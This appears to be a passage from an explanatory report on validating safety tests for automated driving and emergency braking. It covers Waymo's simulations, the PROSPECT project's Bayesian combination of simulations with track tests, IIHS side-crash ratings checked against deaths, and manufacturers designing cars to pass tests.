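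Waymo chooses test situations from human crash data, its own driving and what its experts think could go wrong where it operates. It stages some of them on a closed track and records what the car's sensors detect. Engineers make simulations from these recordings and from recordings of public roads, and create some wholly artificial ones. They run the driving software in these simulations and compare its collisions and estimated serious injuries with those of a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo did in its replays of the Chandler crashes.

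Staging has an advantage over those replays because track recordings contain real sensor data, which police files lack. Waymo can also stage conflicts that have never killed anyone. But if new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the simulator has to calculate what the sensors would have detected from the new position, so the result is no longer purely a measurement.

Like the replays, the method leaves out danger that the automated car itself creates, for instance by passing a stopped school bus. Such mistakes need separate tests, like Waymo's parking-lot session in Austin, but a session about the car's own reactions could easily miss a remote assistant's error.

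Waymo writes these tests and sets the standard for passing them. Its low rate of serious crashes on the road is consistent with the tests being useful, but three serious crashes are far too few to show whether software that does better in the tests also hurts fewer people.

### Combining simulations with track tests

PROSPECT, a European Union research project, developed prototype systems that brake or steer to avoid cyclists and pedestrians. In *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019) estimated how many lives these systems would save. They sorted German crash reconstructions into types, such as a car turning left across a cyclist's path, and simulated 1,934 of these crashes with a model of the braking system in the car. In the main version, the system avoided 59 per cent of the crashes and reduced the impact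 speed in the rest.

The project also ran 44 matching tests on closed tracks, with robots driving the cars and dummies as the cyclists and pedestrians. Kovaceva and colleagues combined the two sets of results with Bayes' rule. For each type of crash and each starting speed, they described the probability of avoiding the crash by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. If the system avoided the crash in a simulations and failed in b, the curve before the track tests is Beta(a, b). After n track tests with s successes, it becomes:

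Beta(a + w × s, b + w × (n − s))

The number w sets how much one track test counts compared with one simulation. Kovaceva and colleagues set w to 2 because the track tests involved a real car.

One type of crash involved a car turning left and a cyclist coming from the left. At a starting speed of 15 km/h, the simulations gave a Beta(20, 11) distribution for the chance of avoiding the crash. The project ran one track test at that speed and the car avoided the dummy, so the distribution became Beta(22, 11). The middle estimate rose from about 65 to 67 per cent.

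To get from crashes to casualties, they needed the speed of the collisions that remained. If f(v) is the number of collisions at speed v, and r(v) is the risk that a collision at that speed causes a death or a serious injury, then the expected number of casualties is:

E(N) = ∫ f(v) × r(v) dv

They calculated this with and without the braking system, scaled the difference up from the German sample to the whole European Union, and reduced it to allow for cars without the system and drivers who switch it off. They estimated that the system would prevent between 264 and 317 deaths a year if a fifth of cars had it and 82 per cent of drivers left it on.

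The track tests had little influence on the estimated reduction in deaths. Ignoring them gives a reduction of 78 per cent in the crashes studied, before any scaling, and counting each test as ten simulations gives 79 per cent. The choice made more difference for serious injuries, with reductions of 58 and 63 per cent respectively.

Giving the track tests more weight could only raise the estimate, because the cars avoided the dummy in all 44. Kovaceva and colleagues remark that dummies are expensive and easily damaged, so projects may run only the tests that they expect to pass. The formula does not correct for this selection bias. It treats each success as a fair sample of what the car would do, but a success is much weaker evidence when the test was chosen because the car was likely to pass. In the example, one failure at 15 km/h would have lowered the estimate to about 61 per cent. There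 were no track tests for pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction, the type of crash in which the simulated system did worst, avoiding only 22 per cent.

Choosing the tests from crash records would reduce this problem. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, studied police-reported crashes between vehicles and bicycles and then tested two braking systems in common crash situations. A system's poor performance in a common situation then lowers the estimate of how many crashes it would prevent, even if the test destroys a dummy.

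Kovaceva and colleagues also suggest updating their result with real crashes after the systems go on sale. The estimate would then depend less and less on the simulations. However, researchers would need to know how many crashes the system had avoided, and avoided crashes seldom leave a record. In practice, they would have to compare cars with and without the system, as Cicchino did.

### Can a test stand in for deaths?

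Forecasts made before a system is in wide use can be far too optimistic. Cicchino cites an estimate by Haus and colleagues (2019) that pedestrian braking could reduce the risk of pedestrian deaths by 84 to 87 per cent, but she found little or no clear reduction in deaths and serious injuries. Her finding does not refute the estimate, which was for an optimally designed system, but the estimate would have been badly wrong as a forecast for the cars then on sale.

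Crash tests, which measure how well a car protects its occupants in a collision, have a better record. In the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side of a car at 31 mph. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, checked the ratings against about ten years of American crashes. They allowed for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers hit on the left side were less likely to die by these amounts:

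| Side-test rating | Reduction in the driver's risk of death |
|---|---|
| Marginal | 49% |
| Acceptable | 64% |
| Good | 70% |

Data on deaths can validate a laboratory test. Drivers' risk of death falls as the car's rating improves, although the difference between acceptable and good is small. If 100 drivers died in cars rated poor, about 36 would have died in the same crashes in cars rated acceptable, and about 30 in cars rated good.

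The study also shows how laboratory tests can partly replace deaths as evidence. Teoh and Lund had to wait years for enough people to die, and by then manufacturers had replaced many of the cars, but the test had stayed the same. Once deaths have confirmed that a test measures something important, engineers can use it on a new model before anyone has died in one.

A crash-avoidance test is harder to validate than a side-impact test. Teoh and Lund compared people who had all been in a side collision, so they did not need to know how far anyone had driven. A braking system is supposed to prevent the collision, which would keep the car out of the data, so researchers need mileage or a substitute for it. The side test also measures mainly the car's structure and airbags, which work in much the same way whoever is driving, whereas how well partial automation works depends on what the driver does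 while it is on.

A validated test can lose its value once manufacturers design for it, though sometimes designing for it does only good. When IIHS made pedestrian braking a condition of its safety awards in 2019, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered the feature, and two years later nearly nine in ten did. But the rating used only daylight tests, so a system that performed poorly at night could earn the top score.

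Frontal crash tests are a clearer example. In 2012, IIHS began testing how well cars protect the driver when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016, it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. The driver's side had improved, but its rating no longer reliably indicated the strength of the whole front of the car.

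Nobody can yet compare test results with deaths for automated driving systems the way Teoh and Lund did for car models. They had many models with different ratings and a decade of deaths among millions of cars. Most driverless miles in America come from Waymo, which does not publish test scores for each software release and whose cars have been in only a handful of fatal crashes. Researchers could start with injuries, which are more common, if Waymo and its competitors ran the same tests and published the results alongside their mileage.
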